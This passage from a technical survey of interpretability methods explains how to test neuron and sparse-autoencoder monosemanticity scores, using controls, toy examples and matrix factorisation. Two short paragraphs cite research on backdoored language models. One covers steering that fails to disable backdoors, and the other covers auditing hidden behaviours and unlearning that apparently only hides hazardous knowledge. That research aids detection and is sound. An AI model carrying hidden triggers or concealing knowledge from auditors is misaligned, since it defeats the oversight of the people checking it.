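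Some neuron measurements pass this check easily. Dravid and colleagues match neurons from two models if each is the other's most correlated counterpart, and call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. Two copies of Pythia-410M with different random starting weights had 106 matches among 98,304 neurons before training and 5,178 after. In a second control, the researchers shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair, so that the activations being compared came from different tokens. This left about 20 to 100 matches, regardless of model size.

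### Random directions

The next comparison keeps the trained network but replaces the neuron with a random direction in the same layer. If random directions score as well as neurons, the score is no reason to prefer neurons as units. In the toy layer, the direction 0.6A + 0.8B outputs 1.4 on cats, 0.6 on cars and 0.8 on dogs. Its MS is 0.38, while neurons A and B each have an MS of 0.50, so the neurons do better than the mixture on this measure.

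In a real layer, a random direction combines thousands of neurons and is active on almost every input. A score that rewards sparsity will favor single neurons just because they are active less often. Setting the direction's weaker activations to zero until it is active as often as the neuron makes the comparison fairer.

SAEs need a similar control because training can compensate for poor directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that used random directions or random activation patterns. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones scored 0.90, so the learned directions can explain little of the score.

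Random directions are also a useful control for causal claims. In *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger) in 16 language models. Pushing the models' activations along a direction that an earlier study had used to detect such behavior worked no better than pushing them along random directions. Without that comparison, any change in the models' behavior could have looked like evidence that the direction controlled the backdoor.

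### Other datasets and weaker activations

Evaluators should then repeat the measurement on different data, because a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT. The neuron appeared to have one meaning on one dataset, another on a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, and a third on a collection of books.

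*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, describes the design. Annotators looked for a shared property in the top ten sentences for each neuron, and the researchers repeated this with the same neurons on four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes:

- Each dataset has peculiarities of its own.
- BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction may resemble one another.
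- Annotators make mistakes.

If the second cause is at work, random directions should also appear meaningful, so the previous check should catch it.

According to Shone and Dunlap, this sensitivity to the dataset was one of the observations that turned researchers away from neurons. But neuron 221 is one coordinate of the embedding that BERT's final layer produces, so the result is weaker evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers.

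Changing the mix of inputs can change a neuron's score even when the neuron's meaning looks the same. Neuron A's overlap with "cat" is 0.5 when cats and cars are equally common, but 0.9 when cats are nine times as common as cars. An evaluator should therefore write the description, or choose the best-matching label, on one dataset and test it unchanged on another. A neuron fails if its score drops sharply, or if the description that fits best on the second dataset is unrelated to the original.

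Taking examples from a mixed collection of text provides some protection against patterns that come from a single dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token, using the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. It found that each set of top examples came from at least two of these datasets. This makes a shared pattern more convincing, though the check doesn't cover kinds of text that never appear among the top examples.

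The range of activations matters for the same reason. As the Socrates example showed, a description can fit a neuron's strong activations and miss the weaker ones, so it is better to report separate scores for strong, medium and weak activations. Real neurons may show this pattern in a milder form. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depended more on stronger activations, and that they could describe those activations more precisely. A description tested only on strong activations may therefore cover most of what a neuron does for the model but only a few of the occasions when it is active.

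### Damaging the labels

The scoring formula itself may be at fault. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, test formulas on labels that are obviously wrong. In their simplest example, a neuron fires on pets, and the dataset has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A measure that uses only the images that activate the neuron gives "animal" a perfect score, because all of those images show animals. A measure that uses only the images that match the label gives "dog" a perfect score, because both dogs activate the neuron. Of the three labels, only "pet" gets a perfect score from intersection over union.

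Two tests check whether a single-neuron score can be trusted. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the correct labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test imitates a description that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, and the correct labels match it exactly. The table shows what happens when an evaluator removes 50 of the labels or adds labels to 100 random inputs that do not activate the neuron.

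| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs with the label | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of labeled inputs that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
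| Correlation, 100 activating and 100 random other inputs | 1 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

AUC is the probability that a random labeled input activates the neuron more than a random unlabeled one, with ties counting as half. The missing labels barely change AUC because the 50 mislabeled inputs are far outnumbered by the 9,900 correct ones. Accuracy detects neither kind of damage, for the same reason.

The last two rows use the same formula on different samples. When half of the sample is activating inputs, only about one of the 100 false labels appears in the other half, and the correlation stays at 0.99. Bills et al. and Choi et al. both tested descriptions on samples rich in strong activations, so their correlations are poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad.

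Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures in this way, on language and vision models. Only five passed: correlation over an unbiased sample, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score combines the first two rows of the table into one number. The area under the precision-recall curve is closely related to average precision, the basis of FADE's purity measure. FADE's clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of AUC, which is not one of the five, so they need to be used with another measure. Passing is a minimum requirement, and a measure that passes can still give misleading results on a bad dataset.

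MS uses no labels, but an evaluator can test it by replacing images instead of altering labels. If a latent fires equally on 50 photographs of koalas and on nothing else, replacing half of them with random photographs leaves only a quarter of the pairs with two koalas, so MS falls sharply. MS fails the test for the koala detector that is also active on every other image, because the score would hardly change even if random photographs replaced all 50 koalas.

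### Behind the layer average

An average over a layer can hide two groups of neurons that differ widely. Dravid and colleagues measured the selectivity of language-model neurons by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities,

K = mean((x − μ)⁴) / σ⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean of the similarities x and σ is their standard deviation. K is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. In the Pythia models, average K rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero among the others.

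For the image model OpenCLIP, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images showed a single coherent feature. At each model size, it judged five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five matching sets of other neurons. As model size increased, the share that passed rose for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as Nᵅ, where N is the total number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons. Because Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, the average selectivity of all neurons can fall even when Rosetta neurons become more selective. In the comparison of Pythia models trained from different starting weights, Rosetta neurons made up 12.5% of the neurons in the 70-million-parameter model and 5.3% in the 410-million-parameter one. If their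 average selectivity doubled from 4 to 8 between the two models while all other neurons stayed at 0, the average for the whole model would still fall from 0.50 to 0.42. An evaluator who saw only the averages would conclude that neurons had become less selective.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of limited capacity. Features have importance w_r = r^(−β), where r is the feature's rank and β is greater than 1. The network chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature, s_r, so as to maximize

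Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature is worth more than further cleaning an already clear one. The best allocation is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β). A larger network therefore isolates more features and makes the most important ones cleaner, but the isolated features correspond to a shrinking share of its neurons. The measured exponents would imply a β between about 1.4 and 2.

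The model assumes that the network has more features than neurons, which Linsefors and Cammarata doubt for MLP layers. The measurements are also compatible with other explanations for the low scores. Kurtosis measures a neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary, so a neuron that mainly activates a later neuron could have a kurtosis near zero and still do only one thing. Dravid and colleagues present their measures as proxies for monosemanticity. When the average of any score changes, an evaluator should check whether the neurons themselves changed or the average now covers a different mix of neurons.

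### Selectivity and importance

Researchers often assume that the clearest neurons are also the ones worth studying. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using image classifiers. Their class selectivity index is

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. They then removed units and measured the loss of accuracy. In the toy layer, the two measurements point in opposite directions.

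| Neuron | Selectivity | Images with a wrong output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A (cats and cars) | 0.5 | 25% |
| B (cats and dogs) | 0.5 | 25% |
| C (cats only) | 1 | 0% |

Real classifiers were less extreme, but Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was at best weakly related to its importance. Removing a unit that responded mainly to one class was generally no more harmful than removing one with no obvious preference.

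Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) refined the result in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it reduced overall accuracy, but it was a good predictor of the damage to individual classes. Removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. An evaluator who measures only the average effect can therefore miss the class-specific importance that a selective neuron is likely to have.

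Class selectivity also differs from monosemanticity. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it has low class selectivity even if it detects only wheels. The two studies show that class selectivity, a common score, does not predict a neuron's overall importance in image classifiers. They leave open whether other scores predict importance in language models.

More recently, Dravid and colleagues reported that removing all of a model's Rosetta neurons sharply degrades its performance. This shows that the group matters, but not that its most selective neurons matter most. To test that, an evaluator would remove neurons one at a time, rank them by how much the model's output changes, and compare this ranking with the ranking by score. Removing small groups of neurons with similar scores would also help, because removing one neuron may have little effect if others compensate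 for it.

A score that fails this check can still measure coherence accurately, but researchers can't use it to decide which neurons to study first.

### Training towards the score

If monosemantic neurons help a network, training it to have more of them might improve its performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tried this in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They trained image classifiers to minimize

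classification loss − α × average class selectivity

A positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. Discouraging selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by more than 2%. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2% when selectivity was cut almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every model and dataset tested.

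Experiments that penalize class selectivity during training provide stronger evidence than removing units from a finished network, because the network can adapt as it trains. They show that class-selective units are largely unnecessary for good performance. The penalty suppresses class-specific units such as a cat detector but has little effect on general-purpose ones such as a wheel detector, so the experiments do not show that interpretable units are harmful.

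Later studies of monosemanticity reached opposite conclusions. In *Learning from Emergence* (2023), Wang, Di and colleagues proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They devised a score quick enough to compute during training, used it to suppress such neurons, and reported better results on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. Yan, Xiang and colleagues replied in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) that the link between lower monosemanticity and better performance did not hold when they changed the model. They encouraged monosemanticity while training language models on people's preferences between answers, and also reported better results.

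The two groups changed different things, so their interventions were not opposites. Wang and colleagues acted on individual neurons that their score identified as monosemantic, while Yan and colleagues reduced the correlations between features, which they used as a stand-in for monosemanticity. Both methods also regularize the network, meaning that they restrict how it can fit the training data. Regularization often improves performance for reasons unrelated to interpretability. To separate this effect from that of changing monosemanticity, a researcher could apply an equally strong penalty that leaves the score unchanged.

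Training can also raise a score without making the network easier to understand. For example, a penalty based on MS could favor a unit that fires only on two nearly identical photographs. Jermyn and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew every feature in their toy networks, which became more monosemantic without an increase in loss. In a real network, an evaluator should test the trained model with a second score that was not used in training. If only the targeted score has improved, the network has probably not become easier to understand.

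### Practical use

The most direct reason to trust a score is that it is useful for a practical task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examined this by applying eight measures to more than 200 SAEs. Some measures were conventional proxies, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, and others tested whether an SAE could separate concepts or help remove knowledge from a model. SAEs that did better on the proxies did not reliably do better on the tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the proxies but substantially better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with the size of the SAE. A developer who relied on the proxies would therefore have chosen the wrong SAE for separating concepts.

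Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks without training any new tools. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on each neuron's top-activating passages, its written description and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

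They also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. The fine-tuned models had known hidden behaviors, such as backdoors, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. In another case study, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how they hid it.

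These results support the descriptions and J-lens readings that guided the choice of neurons. They are less informative about numerical scores, because a neuron's score may not match its usefulness. A better test would compare neurons that appear to represent the same concept but differ in their scores.

Dravid and colleagues came close to this with two neurons that fire on JavaScript, only one of which is a Rosetta neuron. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages, taking the functions that activated it most until they had 16 million tokens. They then continued training GPT-2 on the selected functions and measured its perplexity (lower means better predictions) on new JavaScript.

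| Selection method | F1 score | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Other neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron was almost as good as the true labels. The other neuron seemed to respond to web programming more broadly, though this was not obvious from its top examples in ordinary text. The test covered only one pair of neurons and one programming language, and the researchers picked the Rosetta neuron because it was selective for JavaScript. But the same design would work for any score. Researchers could choose neurons on one dataset, use them for a task on another, and check whether the higher-scoring ones do better.

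## Testing whether a group of neurons explains more than its members

The scores so far judge neurons one at a time, but a network does not read them that way. Each later neuron adds up the outputs of many earlier ones, so a concept that no single neuron tracks may be easy to read from two or three of them together. A researcher can test this by comparing the best single neuron for a concept with the best small group:

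1. Collect labelled inputs, some with the concept and some without, and set part of them aside as test data.
2. Use the rest to find the neuron, and the activation threshold, that best detect the concept.
3. Use the same inputs to find the best group of k neurons for several values of k, and fit a weight for each neuron.
4. Score every winner on the test data and plot the score against k.

The usual score is F1. Precision, P, is the share of detected inputs that really have the concept. Recall, R, is the share of inputs with the concept that the detector finds. Then

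F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the curve is flat, one neuron does as well as any group. If it climbs and levels off at k = 3, three neurons contain most of the information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract.

### The toy layer as a group

The best single neuron for "car" in the toy layer is A. It fires on every car, so its recall is 1. But half of the images that activate it show cats, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Subtracting B removes the cats, because A − B is 1 on cars, 0 on cats and empty scenes, and −1 on dogs.

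| Concept | Best single neuron | F1 | A and B together | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | C | 1 | A + B above 1.5 | 1 |
| Car | A | 0.67 | A − B above 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog | B | 0.67 | B − A above 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty | A or B, when it is 0 | 0.67 | A + B below 0.5 | 1 |

Neurons A and B each scored 0.5 on several of the earlier measures, yet together they identify all four kinds of image. A layer can therefore encode the kind of image unambiguously even if each of its neurons scores only 0.5.

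For "cat", the test picks C, which the network never uses, and finds no benefit from a group. The test can also pick a group the network doesn't use, because A − C separates cars as well as A − B does. Like the other input-based scores, this test measures what an observer can decode from a layer, not what the network uses.

### When a group can help

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when one SAE unit is enough to detect a concept. Their results apply to ReLU units and to groups that detect a concept only when every member fires. They treated each input as a point in activation space and drew the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents, around all the examples of a concept.

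One unit can separate the concept from all other inputs only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of those inputs. A group can do so as long as no other input lies inside the concept's hull, which is a weaker condition. If one does, no group of this kind can separate the concept, however large the group.

Plotting A against B puts the four kinds of image at the corners of a square. Cars occupy one corner, so a single unit that computes ReLU(A − B) can pick them out. No single unit can detect "cat or empty", because cats and empty scenes occupy opposite corners and the line between them crosses the line between cars and dogs. Two units together can, if one outputs zero only for cars and the other only for dogs. If a fifth kind of image lay in the middle of the square, even a group could not separate "cat or empty" from it. The theorems establish whether suitable units could exist,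 but training may not find them.

The result also depends on the rule for combining neurons. Requiring every member to fire can raise precision but never recall, while accepting any member has the opposite effect. A weighted sum can raise either one, and it can also subtract one neuron's activation from another's, which is how A − B detects cars.

### Controls for a group's extra freedom

A group has more ways to fit the data than a single neuron, so it will usually score higher even if it has no special connection to the concept. In the toy layer, there are 16 ways to label the four kinds of image as having or lacking a made-up concept. Single neurons can fit 8 of them perfectly, A and B together can fit 14, and all three neurons can fit all 16. A perfect score from three neurons is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept.

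One control is to repeat the whole search with random labels. If the researcher shuffles the labels across individual inputs, the score on test data should fall to chance, and a higher score suggests a leak between the training and test data. In a stricter version, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Memorised labels also work on the test data because the same words recur there, so the score shows how much a group of that size can memorise. The important result is how much higher the group scores on the real concept than on these random labels.

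A second control replaces the chosen neurons with a random group of the same size and fits new weights. If 50 random neurons do almost as well as the best 50, the information is spread through the layer rather than concentrated in the chosen neurons.

The researcher should also penalize a group for its size, measured by the number of bits needed to specify its members. In a layer of 12,288 neurons, specifying one neuron takes log₂ 12,288, or 13.6 bits, and specifying a group of five takes about 61 bits, not counting the weights. A simpler rule is to report the smallest group whose score is within a fixed margin of the best. Without such a rule, the longest list of neurons tends to score best, although it is the hardest to use as an explanation.

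Finally, the comparison needs new data, preferably from another source, and enough concepts to show that the gain is general. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a careful design for this, although its purpose is to compare two SAEs. It covers 113 labelled tasks in 60 families, with groups of one, two and five units and ten random seeds. It averages results across seeds within each task, then resamples whole families 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 113 as independent would understate the uncertainty.

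### Filters in image classifiers

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made an early large comparison of single neurons with groups of neurons. They studied filters, which are neurons that an image classifier applies at every position in the image. Their data came from more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each concept, they chose the best filter on training images and scored it on validation images, a separation that *Network Dissection* had not made. They then fitted a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer and scored it the same way.

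In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 75.7% of concepts when the task was to mark the concept's location, and for 88.1% when it was to say whether the concept was present. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the combination to the filters with the largest weights, presence scores levelled off at about 50 filters for most categories, but at only about 15 for scenes. Location scores peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

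In the presence task, the combination did worse than the best filter on 133 concepts, and 103 of these exceptions had at most 20 positive training images. With so few examples, the combination had fitted chance patterns in them. The controls matter because the combination might have appeared to win if it had been tested only on training images.

Still, for about 82% of the concepts in that layer, filters that located the concept better on their own tended to receive larger weights in the combination. So when even the best filter has a low score, it is often one of several filters that locate the concept together.

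### Sparse probing in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied the test to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, to detect more than 100 features of text.

Finding the best group is hard because a layer of 12,288 neurons contains about 2 × 10¹⁸ groups of five. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as taking the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the feature. For small groups, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that provably finds the best group. The choice of shortcut can change the curve. When *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the experiment with correlated concepts, selecting neurons by their weights in a larger classifier worked better for small groups, but selecting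 them by the difference in averages generally became better somewhere between five and ten neurons.

The clearest case for a group was the phrase "social security". The probe's training data contrasted each such phrase with word pairs that contained only one of its words, and on those data many single neurons seemed to detect the phrase almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. But the summed activation of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. The sum works because the neurons have different unrelated triggers. If each fired on 1% of other phrases, independently of the other two, all three would fire together on only one in a million.

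A single neuron was often enough to detect a broader feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost exclusively on French text or on code in the programming language Go. To test whether the models use these neurons, they set the French neuron in the smallest model to 0, which raised the loss on French text by 8%. Removing one neuron from the largest model raised it by only 0.2%.

A curve that rises with k can mean several things. Suppose a probe for "athlete" needs five neurons. The model may store the concept in superposition across neurons with unrelated meanings, or it may have one clear neuron for each of five sports. A researcher can distinguish these by checking whether the neurons fire together, because only one of the sport neurons should fire for most athletes. That check fails for a concept such as "living female footballer", which a model could represent with separate,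 clear neurons for "living", "female" and "football". These would all fire together, as neurons in superposition would. Then the researcher has to examine what else activates each neuron.

### Combining SAE latents

The same ambiguity affects the largest recent gain from groups. Hu and colleagues compared SAE latents, which they call atoms, with the 2,135 usable categories of HowNet, a hand-made dictionary that breaks the meanings of words into basic components. For each category, they searched every layer of a language model for the latent that best matched its entries. They then built a group by repeatedly adding the latent that raised F1 most, counting an entry as detected if any member fired on it.

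| Model | F1, best latent | F1, group | Average group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

Almost all of the gain came from recall. In Gemma-2-2B, the best latent had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.23, while the group had the same precision and a recall of 0.99. The typical latent was therefore much narrower than the human category, and the group combined many of these narrow latents. This is closer to the example of the athlete with five sport neurons than to the example of the three neurons for "social security".

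It also fits another of their findings. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, SAEs with higher stability had more monosemantic latents, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The monosemanticity score was the share of a latent's activating inputs, usually ten, that a single specific idea could explain. A latent can score high and still cover only a small part of a human concept.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Hu and colleagues used the same entries to choose each group and to calculate its F1, and they report no test with shuffled categories. They also had many latents to choose from, since Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries contained about 3.8 million across 26 layers, or roughly 31 for every entry in HowNet, and a group could have up to 800 members.

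Some of the groups look meaningful. Two latents covered all eight entries for Malawi, and the only extra entry was "Kwacha", its currency. The group for bacteria is less convincing. It needed 109 latents to cover 370 of 371 entries, and it also picked up 49 others, including "game theory" and "state funeral". A manual check found only five of those 49 clearly belonged. Running the search on random categories of the same sizes would show how much of the 0.81 it can reach without any real structure.

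### Asking people to compare neurons and directions

A group of neurons may detect a labelled concept well and still be hard for a person to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons in three online experiments with 481 participants.

On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The units were 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, and 80 directions matched to them. To find a matching direction, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated the neuron, broke the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

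| Experiment | Classifier | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, the two sets of images often showed different kinds of thing, so a participant could reject a monkey because monkeys appeared only in the wrong set, without noticing the pattern that activated the unit. In the second, Colin and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by choosing weakly activating images from the same or related categories. Accuracy fell slightly for neurons and rose slightly for directions, so the gap nearly doubled. The researchers judged the control only partly successful.

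The directions also mattered to the classifiers, so their advantage was not just a result of choosing clear patterns that the network ignored. Small changes to a direction affected the output about as much as small changes to its matching neuron in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

ResNet50 looked more readable than the other classifier on directions, but the two were statistically indistinguishable on single neurons. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons, which would explain why testing its neurons individually underestimates its readability.

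These experiments are good evidence that people find a fitted direction easier to recognise than a typical neuron, but weaker evidence that concepts require groups of neurons. The method fitted each direction to 300 images and chose it from ten candidates, but did neither for the neuron. Participants may have seen some of those 300 images. A fairer test would also choose the best of ten neurons for the same images, and would show participants only images not used in the fitting.

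### The case for single neurons

Groups can seem more necessary than they are when researchers misread individual neurons. Fong and Vedaldi found a filter that helped to detect sheep, horses and cows. It appears to respond to the torso of a grazing animal, though the three separate labels make it look like a mixture. Separating a neuron's positive and negative activations can also prevent misreading, and Goodfire's evidence suggests that most neurons then have one main function.

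*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives the best evidence that learned combinations often match single neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. Each feature can read and write any direction, so it can combine any number of neurons. Yet in 13 public transcoders, many features closely matched one neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they wrote. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

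The matches also tended to reappear after retraining. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close counterpart in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a single neuron. The features that did not recur may reflect chance in training more than the original layer. The pattern was weaker in the largest transcoder, with a million features, where only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features matched a single neuron.

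On a standard set of 113 probing tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features in all eight models tested. If transcoders can combine neurons but their features often match individual ones, and their other features do not detect concepts better, there is little reason to start with groups. This argument is strongest for late layers. In early layers, few transcoder features matched individual neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found most of their evidence of superposition there.

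### The case for groups

In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase had a high AUC, 0.988 on average. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for almost none of the neurons, compared with 75.6% of transcoder features. This result is hard to explain in terms of single neurons.

The two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. With an AUC of 0.988, a position without the phrase ranks above an occurrence of it 1.2% of the time. In a million positions, about 12,000 would rank above a typical occurrence, even if the phrase appeared only ten times. The neuron carries information about the phrase but is not specific to it. The three neurons for "social security" show how a network can recover such a phrase by combining neurons that are individually unreliable.

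Combinations also let a network represent far more concepts. A layer of 1,000 neurons can dedicate one neuron to each of at most 1,000 concepts, but it has 500,500 groups of one or two neurons. Many of those groups would not be usable in practice, but a model that has to recognise a very large number of phrases would have to use only a small share of them. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, we still have to explain how the next layer combines them, as with A and B in the toy network.

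Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further and questions whether all computation divides into features. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that the monosemanticity assumption always holds.

One of Smith's examples is a variable that counts the repetitions of a step inside a program. It has a definite role but may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output, so labelling the inputs that activate it would not reveal what it does. In another example, a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large enough dictionary might learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape. Every entry would be clear, but the list would hide the fact that the network handles colour and shape separately.

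A third example is the chess program AlphaZero. If it prefers one move to another because it has searched many moves ahead, there may be no place inside it that represents the reason, because the knowledge lies in the procedure as a whole. The example shows that a system can act on knowledge that no neuron or labelled group of neurons represents. To explain such behaviour, a researcher would have to follow the steps of the computation. However, AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, so the example does not show that language models work this way, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in one.

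## Finding groups of neurons without labels and scoring them

The searches in the previous section start from labelled concepts. Unsupervised methods find groups of neurons first, often by looking for neurons that are active together. Researchers then have to interpret and score the groups, and check that they reflect the network itself and not just the texts it processed.

### Factorising a layer's activations

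Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They run text through a model and put the activations of one MLP layer into a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. SNMF approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ ZY

Z has a row for each neuron and a column for each of k features, where a feature is a weighted combination of neurons. Y has a row for each feature and a column for each token, and its entries give the amount of each feature in each token. Entries of Z can be negative because activations can be, but entries of Y cannot, so the method reconstructs each token's activations by adding features, never subtracting them. To describe a feature, a researcher reads the tokens with the highest entries in its row of Y.

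The algorithm starts with random numbers and alternates between two updates:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The first update uses ordinary least squares to find the best Z for the current Y, with a small constant λ to keep the calculation stable. The second multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor. The symbol ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps only the positive entries of X, and [X]₋ keeps only the absolute values of the negative ones. An entry of Y grows if more of that feature would improve the fit, and shrinks if the current mixture overshoots.

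The algorithm also keeps only the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature.

For a small example, take three neurons and three words:

| Neuron | Monday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

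The next table traces the algorithm with two features, two neurons kept per feature and λ = 0. Each cell under a feature lists that feature's weights on neurons 1, 2 and 3. Each cell under a word lists the amounts of features 1 and 2 for that word.

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Monday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess for Y | | | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Solve for Z | 0.91, 0.73, −0.27 | 0.91, −0.27, 0.73 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
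| Keep the two largest | 0.91, 0.73, 0 | 0.91, 0, 0.73 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Update Y | 0.91, 0.73, 0 | 0.91, 0, 0.73 | 1.70, 0.78 | 1.41, 1.41 | 0.78, 1.70 |
| After many rounds, rescaled | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The final factorisation is exact. Feature 1 looks like "working day" and feature 2 like "weekend", and Friday contains both. The features share neuron 1, and each has one neuron of its own.

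The starting numbers have little effect on the scores. Keeping 1% of the neurons gave better steering than keeping 5% or 10% in all five Llama layers that Shafran and colleagues tested, although keeping 10% gave slightly higher detection scores in four of six layers.

### Scoring the groups by detection and steering

Concept detection tests whether a feature responds to the concept in its description. GPT-4o-mini describes the feature from the tokens that use it most, and a language model then writes five sentences that express the concept and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, the researcher computes the cosine similarity between the feature and the layer's activations at every token, and keeps the highest value. The score is

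S_CD = log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

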